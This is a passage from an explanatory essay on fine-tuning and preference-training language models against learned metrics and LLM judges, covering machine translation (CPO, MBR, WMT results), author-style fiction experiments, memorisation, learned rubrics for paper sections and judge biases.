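Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ turns a difference into a probability as in a reward model's loss, and β sets how much the difference counts. Running two models takes twice the memory and time. If p₀ instead gave every translation the same probability, it would cancel out, leaving

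L_prefer = −log σ( β [log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)] )

Xu and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant. Their proof assumes that p₀ is an ideal model that already matches the preferred translations. DPO normally uses the starting model as p₀, so the proof gives limited support for the shortcut.

Suppose that β is 0.1, as in the experiments, and that the model gives the better translation a log probability of −20 and the worse one −15. The loss is then 0.97. If training swaps the two values, the loss falls to 0.47. But the formula depends only on the gap between them. A model that gave the translations −120 and −115 would also have a loss of 0.97, although it would hardly ever produce either. The final loss therefore adds the ordinary SFT term for the better translation:

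L_CPO = L_prefer − log p(y⁺|x)

The first term widens the gap between the two translations and the second keeps the better one likely.

Xu and colleagues trained ALMA on about 22,000 sentence pairs with LoRA, changing the equivalent of 0.1% of its weights. They compared CPO with DPO and with SFT on the preferred translations alone. These are the average scores on the 2021 and 2022 WMT test sets.

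| | KIWI-XXL, from English | XCOMET, from English | BLEU, from English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 83.47 | 92.85 | | 80.10 | 85.77 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 33.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
| ALMA | 82.66 | 92.76 | 31.87 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| ALMA after SFT on preferred translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 30.90 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| ALMA after DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 30.87 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
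| ALMA after CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 27.03 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

According to the metrics, the SFT targets here were better than the original references. SFT improved translation into English but made scores slightly worse for translation from English, so better targets were evidently not enough to ensure improvement in both directions.

Contrasting y⁺ with a nearly good translation seems to matter a great deal. Xu and colleagues tried replacing each y⁻ with a copy of y⁺ in which words were randomly deleted and neighbouring words swapped. The gain on KIWI-XXL for translation from English shrank from 3.1 points to 0.5. ALMA presumably never produced scrambled sentences anyway, so training it to avoid them helped little.

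### Better translations or better scores?

Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to choose the training pairs and to score the results. They tested in several ways whether this biased the scores. When they chose pairs with KIWI-XXL alone, the XCOMET score for translation from English still rose from 92.76 to 93.97, and KIWI-XXL scores also rose when they chose pairs with XCOMET alone. The two metrics come from the same family, so they may miss the same errors, but scores on BLEURT, which is outside that family, also improved.

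They also argue that if it were easy to score well on the metrics, SFT and DPO on the same pairs would have raised the scores too. I would not rely on this argument, because a method that optimises a target more effectively can also be better at exploiting its flaws.

The human evaluation is more convincing. Four bilingual raters scored English translations of 400 Chinese sentences without knowing which model had produced each one. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average score rose from 4.86 for ALMA to 5.16 after CPO. The raters scored the CPO version higher for about 37% of sentences, the ALMA version higher for 22%, and the two equally for the rest, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

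But only one rater saw each sentence, the test covered one of the ten translation directions, and the raters didn't compare CPO with SFT, GPT-4 or the references. The claim that the model matches or beats GPT-4 is therefore based on the metrics.

For translation from English, BLEU fell from 31.87 to 27.03 while the learned metrics rose. In an appendix passage headed "Stop Using BLEU", Xu and colleagues mention a winning WMT system that scored 64.14 on BLEU for Czech to English, some 20 points above its rivals, although it scored below GPT-4 and their own model on the learned metrics. They suspect that its developers had trained it on text very close to the test set. The method that lowered BLEU for translation from English still brought a clear improvement, at least for translation from Chinese, whereas the rise in BLEU in Google's experiment brought no visible improvement.

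### Choosing translations with a learned metric

A developer can also optimise a learned metric without any further training. Best-of-n sampling works with a reference-free metric. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also picks one of many translations, but it uses a metric that needs a reference and lets the model's other translations stand in for it. From n candidates, it chooses the yᵢ with the highest value of

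average over j ≠ i of metric(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Suppose there are three candidates, and the metric gives A and B a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.8, and B and C 0.6. The averages are 0.85 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.70 for C, so MBR picks A. If the model's samples cover the plausible translations, the one closest to all the others should carry the least risk of being badly wrong. But the metric determines which translation is closest, so its mistakes can affect the choice.

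*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system Unbabel-Tower70B came first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic ranking. When professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it, the system was among the winners in 8 pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, was among them in 9. The task's organisers think the difference probably arose because the system's MBR decoding used COMET, the same learned metric that they had used for the automatic ranking.

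Winning 8 of 11 pairs was still the best result of any participant's system. The metric had exaggerated the lead of a very good translator, which is a much milder failure than the summaries ending in "pls halp".

Optimising a learned metric can also improve translations in ways that people notice. An abstract in the 2025 *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* describes a variant of DPO that uses a learned metric in place of human preferences, and reports gains that human evaluation confirmed. A multilingual model improved in all its languages even when the preference training covered only some of them. Human raters would have had no reason to prefer the results if the model had only learned the metric's quirks.

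The contest's organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use MBR or pick translations by a quality score. They said human evaluation would replace it.

### What better references can do

Translators who produce references often follow the word order and phrasing of the source, which gives their text a slightly foreign style known as translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that measuring overlap with such references penalises systems that translate more naturally.

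For one study, linguists were asked to paraphrase the German references of the 2019 WMT test as much as possible without changing the meaning. In one headline, the bells of St. Martin's fall silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The ordinary translation keeps that order, while in one paraphrase the problems in Harlem's churches are silencing the bells.

The paraphrases changed how three systems were judged. The first was trained only on translated text. The second added a model that rewrites the output to sound more natural. The third was also trained on natural German text paired with its machine translation into English, a technique called back-translation.

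| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU, ordinary references | BLEU, paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated text only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

BLEU ranked the worst system first with ordinary references but ranked the systems correctly with the paraphrases, though the differences are tiny. Across all 22 systems in the 2019 contest, using the paraphrases also raised the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between BLEU and human ratings from 0.72 to 0.79.

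Part of the reason is that the two kinds of reference match different phrases. For the contest's winning system, the four-token sequence that most often matched the ordinary references was the German for ", he said." With the paraphrased references, the top matches included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the phrase for a 7.5 magnitude earthquake, which are better evidence of whether the content is right.

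Raters found the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the references they came from, at 81.8 against 85.3, so the most accurate reference isn't always the most useful one for scoring. Freitag and colleagues think the raters may have marked down unfamiliar sentence structures. The researchers used the paraphrases only for scoring. A model trained on them might learn a more natural style, but also any inaccuracies.

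Their other result may matter more for training targets. They commissioned a second set of ordinary translations and, for each sentence, kept the version that raters preferred. The average accuracy rating rose to 92.8, from 85.3 and 86.7 for the two sets separately. Some of that rise is luck, because taking the higher of two noisy ratings would raise the average even if the translations were equally good. But human review can still remove some bad references.

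The choice of raters also matters. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had professional translators mark individual errors in the output of systems from the 2020 WMT contest. These translators ranked the human translations first by a large margin. WMT's own ratings, some of them from crowdworkers, correlated poorly with theirs. Those systems are long out of date, but a metric trained on careless ratings can still learn to overlook the errors that the raters missed.

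In 2024, annotators' ratings put human references in the winning group for 7 of the 11 language pairs, though they may only have tied with the best systems there. The organisers had also checked the references with a GPT-4-based metric, which flagged the Russian and Hindi ones as weak. The agency behind the Russian translations improved them, and they ended up in the winning group. The Hindi agency insisted its work was flawless, but the annotators later ranked it below the top systems. The metric missed problems with the Ukrainian references, so it can help human reviewers but can't replace them.

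### The 2026 contest

Entrants still optimise for automatic judgements. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry covering all 23 translation directions. A language model translates each passage several times, refining the translation as it goes, and LLM judges then compare the versions in pairs and vote for a winner. In tests on the 2025 data, comparing pairs worked clearly better than scoring each version separately. The LLM judges now fill the role COMET had in 2024, and their preferences may have their own flaws.

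Such judges are also becoming cheaper. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on multilingual translation models, cites the findings paper from the 2026 contest for automatic evaluators, whose title describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators". This helps with measuring quality, but it also gives many more developers a strong target to optimise for.

The organisers have responded by relying less on automatic scores. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to stop using them to drop weak systems and to have people use direct comparisons to evaluate every system except obvious outliers. References have a smaller role too. The task for automatic evaluators provides them for only some language pairs, and these are machine translations that people have edited or that have passed an automatic selection and review (WMT, 2026). Editing can correct a draft's errors but tends to leave much of its wording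 in place, so an overlap metric would favour the system that wrote the draft. WMT ranks the automatic evaluators by how well their scores match people's.

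## Fiction in an author's style, where fine-tuning raised both style and quality

Prize-winning novels make better reference text than most figure captions or commissioned translations. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on one author's books at a time and had it write short passages in that author's style. When models worked from a prompt alone, trained writers preferred human-written imitations for both style and quality. After fine-tuning, they preferred GPT-4o's passages by a wide margin for style and a narrow one for quality.

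### Fifty authors and 28 imitators

With help from five doctoral students in English literature, Chakrabarty and colleagues chose 50 celebrated authors, including Virginia Woolf, Ernest Hemingway, Han Kang and Sally Rooney. For each author, the researchers took a published passage and prepared a description of what happens in it. The task was to write a new version of up to 450 words in the author's style, using that description, 20 other excerpts and an account of how the author writes.

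The human imitators were 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, and nearly all had a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) or were studying for one. They earned $75 for each passage and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, which gave 150 human passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and the researchers paired each human passage with one from a model.

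The fine-tuning part of the experiment covered 30 of the authors, all living, and used only GPT-4o. The researchers bought the authors' books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn these descriptions back into the original passages, leaving the test passage out of the training data. Each copy wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human versions, so the 90 pairs contain only 30 model-written passages.

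Readers picked one passage from each pair without knowing who or what had written either. They saw only the pair when judging quality, but also saw the author's own passage when judging style. Three of the MFA-trained writers and about 20 of the 516 general readers, who had college degrees, judged each pair. The writers never judged their own work.

This comparison separates style from content well because both passages in a pair follow the same description. It also doesn't depend on shared words. The models' passages had ROUGE-L scores of only 0.16 to 0.23 against the authors' originals, yet readers who could see the original usually found the fine-tuned model's version closer to it in style than the human-written one.

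### What an odds ratio of 8 means

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds ratio here divides the odds that readers chose the AI passage by the odds that they chose the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

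A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio above 1 favours the AI. Because of the square, the ratios make preferences look stronger than they are. The paper describes a ratio of 8.16 as an "8-fold preference", but it corresponds to choosing the AI 74% of the time, or about three times as often as the human. The percentages for prompted models in this table are averages of the three models.

| Readers | AI passages | AI chosen for style | Odds ratio | AI chosen for quality | Odds ratio |
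|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompted | 29% | 0.16 | 27% | 0.13 |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned | 74% | 8.16 | 58% | 1.87 |
| General | Prompted | 51% | 1.06 | 57% | 1.82 |
| General | Fine-tuned | 80% | 16.65 | 70% | 5.42 |

The result for style is strong with both groups, but the trained readers' preference for quality is much less certain. The 95% interval around their 58% runs from 52% to 64% and allows for differences between readers, but not for the small number of passages. Each fine-tuned passage accounts for nine of the trained readers' 270 choices, so a few unusually good or bad passages could shift the total noticeably.

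General readers preferred the fine-tuned passages by a wider margin than the trained readers did, but agreed much less with one another about which passages were good. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.12, compared with 0.67 for the trained readers.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) evidently reports the same experiment as the first paper. It describes the same numbers of writers, authors and pairs, under the same ethics approval, but with 131 general readers instead of the 516 in the current version of the first paper. It also counts the majority vote for each pair, which makes the trained readers look more decisive. By that count, trained readers preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of the prompted pairs and the AI passage in 62.2% of the fine-tuned pairs. The second paper adds readers'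 reasons and interviews with 21 of the writers, but it isn't an independent replication.

### GPT-4o before and after

The experiment also tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning, which gives a score for the starting model. Trained readers chose its prompted passages over human ones 32% of the time for style and 19% for quality. They chose passages from the fine-tuned versions 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality. Prompted Claude scored much higher than prompted GPT-4o on quality, at 43%, so comparing against the average of the three models understates GPT-4o's improvement.

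The comparison is imperfect because the prompted passages covered all 50 authors, the fine-tuned ones covered only 30, and nobody compared the two versions of GPT-4o side by side. But Chakrabarty and colleagues also broke down the results by author, combining both groups of readers. The fine-tuned model's share of choices was higher than the prompted models' for 29 of the 30 authors on style and for 24 on quality. The median increase was 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality.

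The references have no quality score. Readers never compared the model's passage with the author's own for quality, because they might have recognised the original or found it online. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o improved a great deal, but not how close its quality came to that of the authors it learned from.

Before readers saw the fine-tuned passages, Chakrabarty and colleagues also had ordinary GPT-4o correct any errors, including any "awkward construction/ logical inconsistency". They explain in the supplement that fine-tuning sometimes led to ungrammatical text or small inconsistencies. They also generated a new passage when the model left out part of the required content, which they say was rare.

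An experiment on fine-tuning ought to measure those kinds of damage. The published scores are for fine-tuned output that an editor had corrected, and without the corrections the model might have lost its narrow lead on quality. The human writers don't seem to have had the same help, since one of their printed passages contains the misspelling "fanatasizing", which a trained reader copied when quoting from it. Such corrections probably matter less for style, where the model's lead was larger.

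### Why style and quality could rise together

The references were far better than anything GPT-4o wrote when prompted, so the model could improve a lot by imitating them. This was often not true of figure captions.

The task also requires few facts that the model can't know. Each training passage came with a detailed description of its content, so the model had less to guess than one trained on headlines or research plans. When the description leaves a gap, an invented detail usually does no harm. In one passage by Ottessa Moshfegh, the narrator buys a television at Best Buy. In fine-tuned GPT-4o's version, she buys it at Circuit City, which doesn't hurt the story but would be an error in a biography.

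Style is also part of what people mean by good writing, at least in fiction. Three trained readers preferred GPT-4o's imitation of Tony Tulathimutte to a human writer's for quality, although they hadn't seen the original passage. They praised its strong narrative voice and humour, and two of them found the human version distant or plain. That voice came from fine-tuning on Tulathimutte's books, so it could lead readers to prefer the model's writing for both style and quality.

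These explanations are all inferences. Testing them would require training on mediocre novels, or on a kind of writing where invented details count as mistakes, and the experiment did neither. Its results do show that style and quality can diverge in fiction. For Kazuo Ishiguro, readers chose the model's passage 94% of the time for style but 49% for quality. For Tulathimutte, they chose it 18% of the time for style but 56% for quality. Across the 30 authors, the two percentages have a correlation of about 0.4. Some of that correlation may come from the human passages, since three weak ones would raise the model's score on both questions.

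Trained readers' judgements of style and quality were also less closely correlated after fine-tuning, at 0.39 compared with 0.64 for prompted models. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that readers had marked down the prompted passages on both counts for sounding like AI, and that once fine-tuning removed this problem, they could like a passage without finding it a close match to the author's style, or the reverse.

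According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, general readers judging quality tended to reward passages that flowed well and were easy to follow, while trained readers wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and syntax. One general reader complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. A reader like that would consider a more faithful imitation worse writing.

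### Losing the chatbot's voice

Fine-tuning may have helped as much by removing GPT-4o's usual style as by adding the author's. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one of 30). Prompted models wrote in clichés and explained feelings that a novelist would leave implicit. In Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz, the narrator clings to shared memories "like a life raft in a sea of your own making". All three trained readers who judged the imitation's style preferred the human version.

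Pangram's scores were higher for passages with more clichés (correlation 0.60). Among the prompted pairs, trained readers tended to reject passages with high scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés account for about 16% of the link between high scores and rejection, or 25% together with two other features of the text, so most of what readers disliked about AI-sounding passages remains unexplained.

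The paper also concludes that fine-tuning weakens the penalty for sounding like AI. The data provide little evidence either way, because hardly any of the fine-tuned passages scored high on the AI detector. For a passage that did, the estimated chance that a trained reader would prefer it for quality ranges from 37% to 89%.

If fine-tuning helped mainly by removing the chatbot's voice, then training on almost any good fiction might have raised quality, even if it didn't match the author being imitated. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test this, but a developer could train one copy of GPT-4o on Ishiguro's novels and another on a mixture of other novelists' work, then ask both for a passage in Ishiguro's style. If readers rated the two passages equally for quality, likeness to Ishiguro would have contributed little to it.

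### Passages from memory

A fine-tuned model might also please readers by repeating good sentences it has memorised. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), including Chakrabarty, found that fine-tuning on novels can bring out a great deal of memorised text. The training was nearly the same as in Chakrabarty's study above. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into passages from books, then tested them with summaries from 81 books held out of the fine-tuning.

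For each summary, they generated 100 passages and looked for runs of at least five words that matched the book. They removed matches that came from the summary itself. Coverage is the share of the book's words that fall inside at least one matching run:

coverage = words in the book matched by any sample ÷ all words in the book

GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4% before fine-tuning. After the models trained on other books by the same author, the average across all three models was 35.2%. In other tests, when the models trained only on Haruki Murakami's books, their average coverage of books by other authors was 48.5%. GPT-4o's coverage of *Coraline* reached 91.9%, and runs longer than 50 words covered more than two thirds of the book.

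Murakami's novels don't contain the text of *Coraline*, so the model must have learned it in pre-training. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on Virginia Woolf's novels, and it reproduced about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as the model trained on Murakami did. A model trained on machine-written stories reproduced very little. They therefore think that fine-tuning restores a model's access to text it memorized in pre-training when the fine-tuning data resembles the pre-training data.

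An experiment with Llama 3.1 405B supports this. Meta published both the base model and the instruction-tuned version, so the two could be compared. The base model's coverage reached 92%. Instruction tuning reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The model had already memorised the text before it was fine-tuned on Murakami. Fine-tuning on fiction may remove the chatbot's voice in a similar way, though Liu and colleagues did not test style.

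This probably doesn't affect the comparison with human writers much. Coverage combines 100 passages for every summary, whereas readers saw one passage for each author. In the same-author tests, about 90% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and fewer than 2% were in runs of 50 or more. A single passage would usually contain much less copied text than the coverage figures suggest.

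Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked for copying. They replaced any output that repeated wording from the author's test passage, then measured how much of each final passage matched the author's complete books. On average, about 4% of the words matched. Five passages had no matches, and the highest share was 10.2%, for Ishiguro. The Colson Whitehead passage had 30 matching words in two phrases, so at least one was 15 words or longer.

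Copying doesn't seem to explain the readers' preferences. Ishiguro and Ian McEwan had the most overlap, but they were among the four authors for whom the model did worst on quality. Across all 30 authors, the correlation between overlap and quality is about −0.1.

Some of the overlap probably comes from the description in the prompt rather than from memory. In the Whitehead passage, the model's output closely follows the original when it calls America "the grandest delusion of them all" and mentions murder, theft and cruelty, but one of the human writers used almost the same words.

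Counting matching words can't detect a passage that the model memorized and paraphrased. Many of the test passages were probably in GPT-4o's pre-training data, even though they were left out of fine-tuning. Having partly memorized the original could help the model with both style and quality. The human writers may have read the books too, but they are less likely to remember whole pages.

Copied wording also creates a legal risk, even where it doesn't affect quality. Copyright protects an author's wording but not their style, and Liu and colleagues warn that people who fine-tune a model for style may reproduce protected sentences without knowing it. Comparing the output only with the passage it was meant to resemble would miss some of this copying, because about 40% of GPT-4o's matching runs of more than 20 words came from a part of the book other than the one summarized.

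### Longer work and lesser-known authors

A 450-word passage can show an author's voice, but it is too short to show whether a model can sustain a plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate a median cost of $81 to fine-tune a model and generate 100,000 words, compared with $25,000 for a novel-length manuscript by one of their writers. They acknowledge that the $81 covers only raw text, which a person would still have to plan, select and edit. Since the fine-tuned model's output needed corrections even at 450 words, editing a whole novel could be expensive.

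The human writers were also imitating other authors, and could choose which ones. But they had 20 excerpts to learn from, while each fine-tuned model was trained on the author's complete works. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as the prompt contained. Beating these writers at a paid imitation exercise is impressive, but it doesn't show that readers would prefer the model's writing to the same writers' own fiction.

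Chakrabarty and colleagues found that neither style nor quality rose detectably with the size of an author's training set, which ranged from 0.89 million to 10.9 million tokens. They take this to mean that a model can imitate an author who has published only a couple of books just as well as a prolific one. That may be true of celebrated authors, who probably appeared many times in GPT-4o's pre-training data, through reviews and quotations as well as their books.

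An unknown writer might be harder to imitate from the same amount of text. Liu and colleagues found that models had memorised more of popular books, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between coverage and a book's number of ratings on Goodreads. If fine-tuning partly works by drawing out what a model has already learned about an author, it would help less with an author few people have read. Most people have also written far less than 0.89 million tokens. Vyborov and colleagues' model learned Elon Musk's way of speaking from much less text, but Musk is also well known.

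Even a perfect imitation of an ordinary writer might not improve quality. The novelists in this experiment wrote much better fiction than prompted GPT-4o did. Someone who fine-tunes a model on their own emails or reports may be training it on references that are worse than its normal output, as many figure captions are.

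## Paper sections where the automatic judge prefers the model to the expert

Fine-tuning on an expert's text makes most sense if the text is better than what the model already writes. For sections of scientific papers, LLM judges mostly prefer the model's version to the expert's. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from a paper, had a model write a replacement, and asked an LLM judge which version was better. The model's section won 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which one judged. The Meta team treats this preference as a fault in the judges and tries to correct it by learning new grading criteria from the original sections. A model trained on these criteria improved, but the team reports no test in which people compared its sections with the originals.

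### What a standard rubric rewards

The writing model received a paper with one section missing (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) and a target length close to the original section's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each wrote and judged sections.

Once the judge graded with standard rubrics, it scored the model's section higher than the authors' every time. Li and colleagues produced these rubrics with a "meta-prompt", a set of instructions that GPT-5.6 had written for generating a rubric from the rest of the paper.

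The initial meta-prompt produces criteria that name the claims, methods and results a strong section must convey, so the rubric is a checklist of the paper's contents. In an invented example, an expert ends a paper with a paragraph on its main lesson. A model's conclusion gives the lesson too, but also lists the datasets, describes the method and repeats the accuracy figures. On four equally weighted criteria, for the datasets, method, figures and lesson, the expert might score 2, 3, 2 and 9 out of 10, an average of 4, and the model 9, 9, 9 and 7, an average of 8.5. The expert loses points for leaving out details that the reader has just read. Li and colleagues call the kind of section this rubric rewards a "mini-paper".

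### Learning a rubric from expert text

Goel and colleagues' rubrics for research plans came from what each paper contained, whereas Li and colleagues look for criteria that separate authors' writing from a model's. They measure this with the gap:

gap = average score of the authors' sections − average score of the model's sections

They then improve the meta-prompt in a loop:

1. A model writes its own version of each missing section.
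2. The current meta-prompt generates a rubric for each section, and a judge scores both versions.
3. A second model, the optimiser, receives the average scores, the names and weights of the criteria, and the judge's brief reasons, starting with the sections where the authors did worst.
4. The optimiser rewrites the meta-prompt to widen the gap in the authors' favour, and the loop starts again.

The first test used 52 sections from 13 papers, eight for learning and five for validation. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the sections, generated the rubrics and judged the results, and Kimi-K2.6 was the optimiser. On the validation papers, the gap rose from −4.2 to +2.76 by the fifth of seven rounds. Because that was the best round and the validation set had only 20 sections, the result probably overstates the method's benefit a little.

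Most of the change came from lower scores for the model, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0. These final averages differ by only 2.3, so they probably don't come from the best round. Even under criteria chosen to favour expert writing, the experts got about half marks.

The learned meta-prompt gives the most weight, 35% to 40%, to keeping out material that belongs in other parts of the paper. The remaining criteria cover careful selection, conciseness, and precise details of the kind the section needs. Under these criteria, the model's list of datasets and figures in the invented example would lower its score, and the authors' single paragraph would probably win.

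### Training on the learned rubrics

Li and colleagues next trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 sections from 561 computer science papers, using GRPO, the RL algorithm Goel and colleagues used. The model wrote 16 versions of each section, and a larger Qwen model scored them with the learned rubrics. The researchers then learned a second set of rubrics against the trained model and trained it on both sets. They kept a third set for testing.

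GPT-5.6 graded the final test. In the table, scores are scaled so that the authors always get 10.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 8.5 |

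The researchers rank each writer by its lowest score, which puts the trained Qwen first with 9.6, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.4. But Claude's lowest score is on the first set of rubrics, which Qwen had trained on, and the two tie on the third set, which neither had trained on.

Qwen's rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third set of rubrics is the best automatic evidence that training helped, because the optimiser had written those rubrics to expose the trained model's remaining faults. The first round looks much more like overoptimisation. It raised the score by 2.9 points on the first rubrics, lowered it by 3.4 on the second and left it unchanged on the third. Some of the 3.4-point drop is expected, because the optimiser designed the second rubrics to catch this model's faults.

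Li and colleagues repeated the method on stories and Wikipedia articles, with a single round of training. The score for continuing a story rose from 2.8 to 8.2, higher than that of any other model tested. The score for Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers think the judge used in training was too weak to recognise good encyclopedia writing. Both tests used the same rubrics as the training.

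In a blind comparison on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's section 16 times and the starting model's twice. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 0.1% of the time. For stories, they preferred the trained model's 19 times and the starting model's once. But the researchers knew what kind of writing the rubrics reward.

The study has no SFT baseline. It also doesn't include RL with the standard rubrics, so it can't separate the benefit of the learned criteria from the benefit of RL against any reasonable rubric.

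### Good writing or human writing?

The optimiser keeps whatever criteria raise the authors' scores relative to the model's, so the criteria can reward any consistent difference between the two, even one readers don't care about. To guard against this, Li and colleagues told the optimiser to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". They also hid the texts from it, so it couldn't pick out a favourite word or punctuation mark. Sections well over or under the target length lost marks, and the final judge came from a different company than the training judge.

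Some of the learned rules still look like habits of particular papers. One treats any mention of the paper's own method in a related-work section as an "immediate critical failure". Li and colleagues break this rule in their own related-work section, which repeatedly explains how their method differs from earlier ones, a comparison many readers want from such a section.

Seven of the nine other models tested, including Qwen before training, scored higher than the authors on the second rubrics. The optimiser's criteria separated the authors from one trained model, but not expert writing from machine writing in general.

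To check whether the rubrics measure quality, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.6's writing with well-written, average and poorly written papers. The papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39, 0.95 and 0.37 respectively, so better papers did score higher. Since even the poorly written papers beat GPT-5.6, either it writes worse than weak authors or the rubrics give text some credit for being human.

This check is also circular, because Muse Spark 1.1 was used to judge which papers were well written. The "expert" papers in the first test were also the 13 it rated highest out of 400. The method therefore relies on an LLM to identify the good writing that is meant to correct LLM judges. There is better evidence for the quality of the stories and Wikipedia articles, because it comes from literary prizes and human editors.

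The story rubrics evidently weren't just rewarding a surface resemblance to human writing. The researchers measured 12 features of the story continuations, such as sentence length and semicolon use, and scored their similarity to the human authors' text from 0 to 1. Training lowered the similarity from 0.68 to 0.61 while the rubric score nearly tripled. The trained model's sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 for the human authors and 13 for the starting model. When the researchers multiplied the rubric reward by the similarity score, similarity rose to 0.71 and the rubric score did not fall.

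Independent evidence would have to come from experts outside the project. They could rank four unlabelled versions of a section: the authors' original and those written by the starting model, an SFT model and the RL model. They could also rank pairs in which people wrote both sections, or models wrote both. If the rubrics agreed with the experts on those pairs, human authorship couldn't explain the agreement. Without such evidence, we can't rule out that the original judges were right about some sections. Professional editors have preferred GPT-4V's figure captions to the authors' own, though for fiction, trained readers preferred human writing to that of prompted models.

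The experts should check accuracy separately, because the learned meta-prompt has no criterion for it. The meta-prompt also ranks a slightly generic passage above a detailed one that includes material belonging in another section. A model trained on such rubrics could learn to avoid risk by saying little, which is a common fault in figure captions.

### Known biases of LLM judges

Even with a good rubric, a judge can be biased, and one common bias is towards length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares twelve judges with human raters. Between 5 and 12 of the judges, depending on the criterion and language, chose the longer response more often than people did. Li and colleagues found that models given no length limit wrote sections up to three times as long as the authors', and that these longer sections tended to score higher.

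Judges can also favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), researchers had reported this by 2023. Li and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, which stops position from favouring either side overall.

A preference for a judge's own outputs, or those of related models, is harder to remove. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it on tasks that a program can check, such as writing a text without commas. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed failed outputs:

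ratio = wrong passes for its own failures ÷ wrong passes for unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no self-preference. On programming tests, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but it reflects a small number of errors, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A panel of judges from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

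*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that hiding the writer's name removed only about 8% of the bias among judges of medical answers. The judges seem to favour the kind of text they produce, whether or not the writer is named.

But not every model favours itself. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that 8 favoured their own outputs, 9 marked them down, and 3 did neither. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and LLaMA judges were slightly biased towards their own families and a Qwen judge slightly against. A related model can deserve its high score, so a study has to separate bias from real differences in quality. *PRIMEAPE* does this by comparing judges with people, and still finds that judges prefer their own family in most pairs of judge and writer.

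Judges' preference for their own model family's writing might explain some of the range from 63.5% to 84.6% in the paper-section test. It can't easily explain the whole result, since Claude and GPT-5.6 also judged each other's sections. But Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree, because they learn from similar data or from one another's outputs. Judges may therefore favour machine writing in general.

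### Learning from researchers' edits

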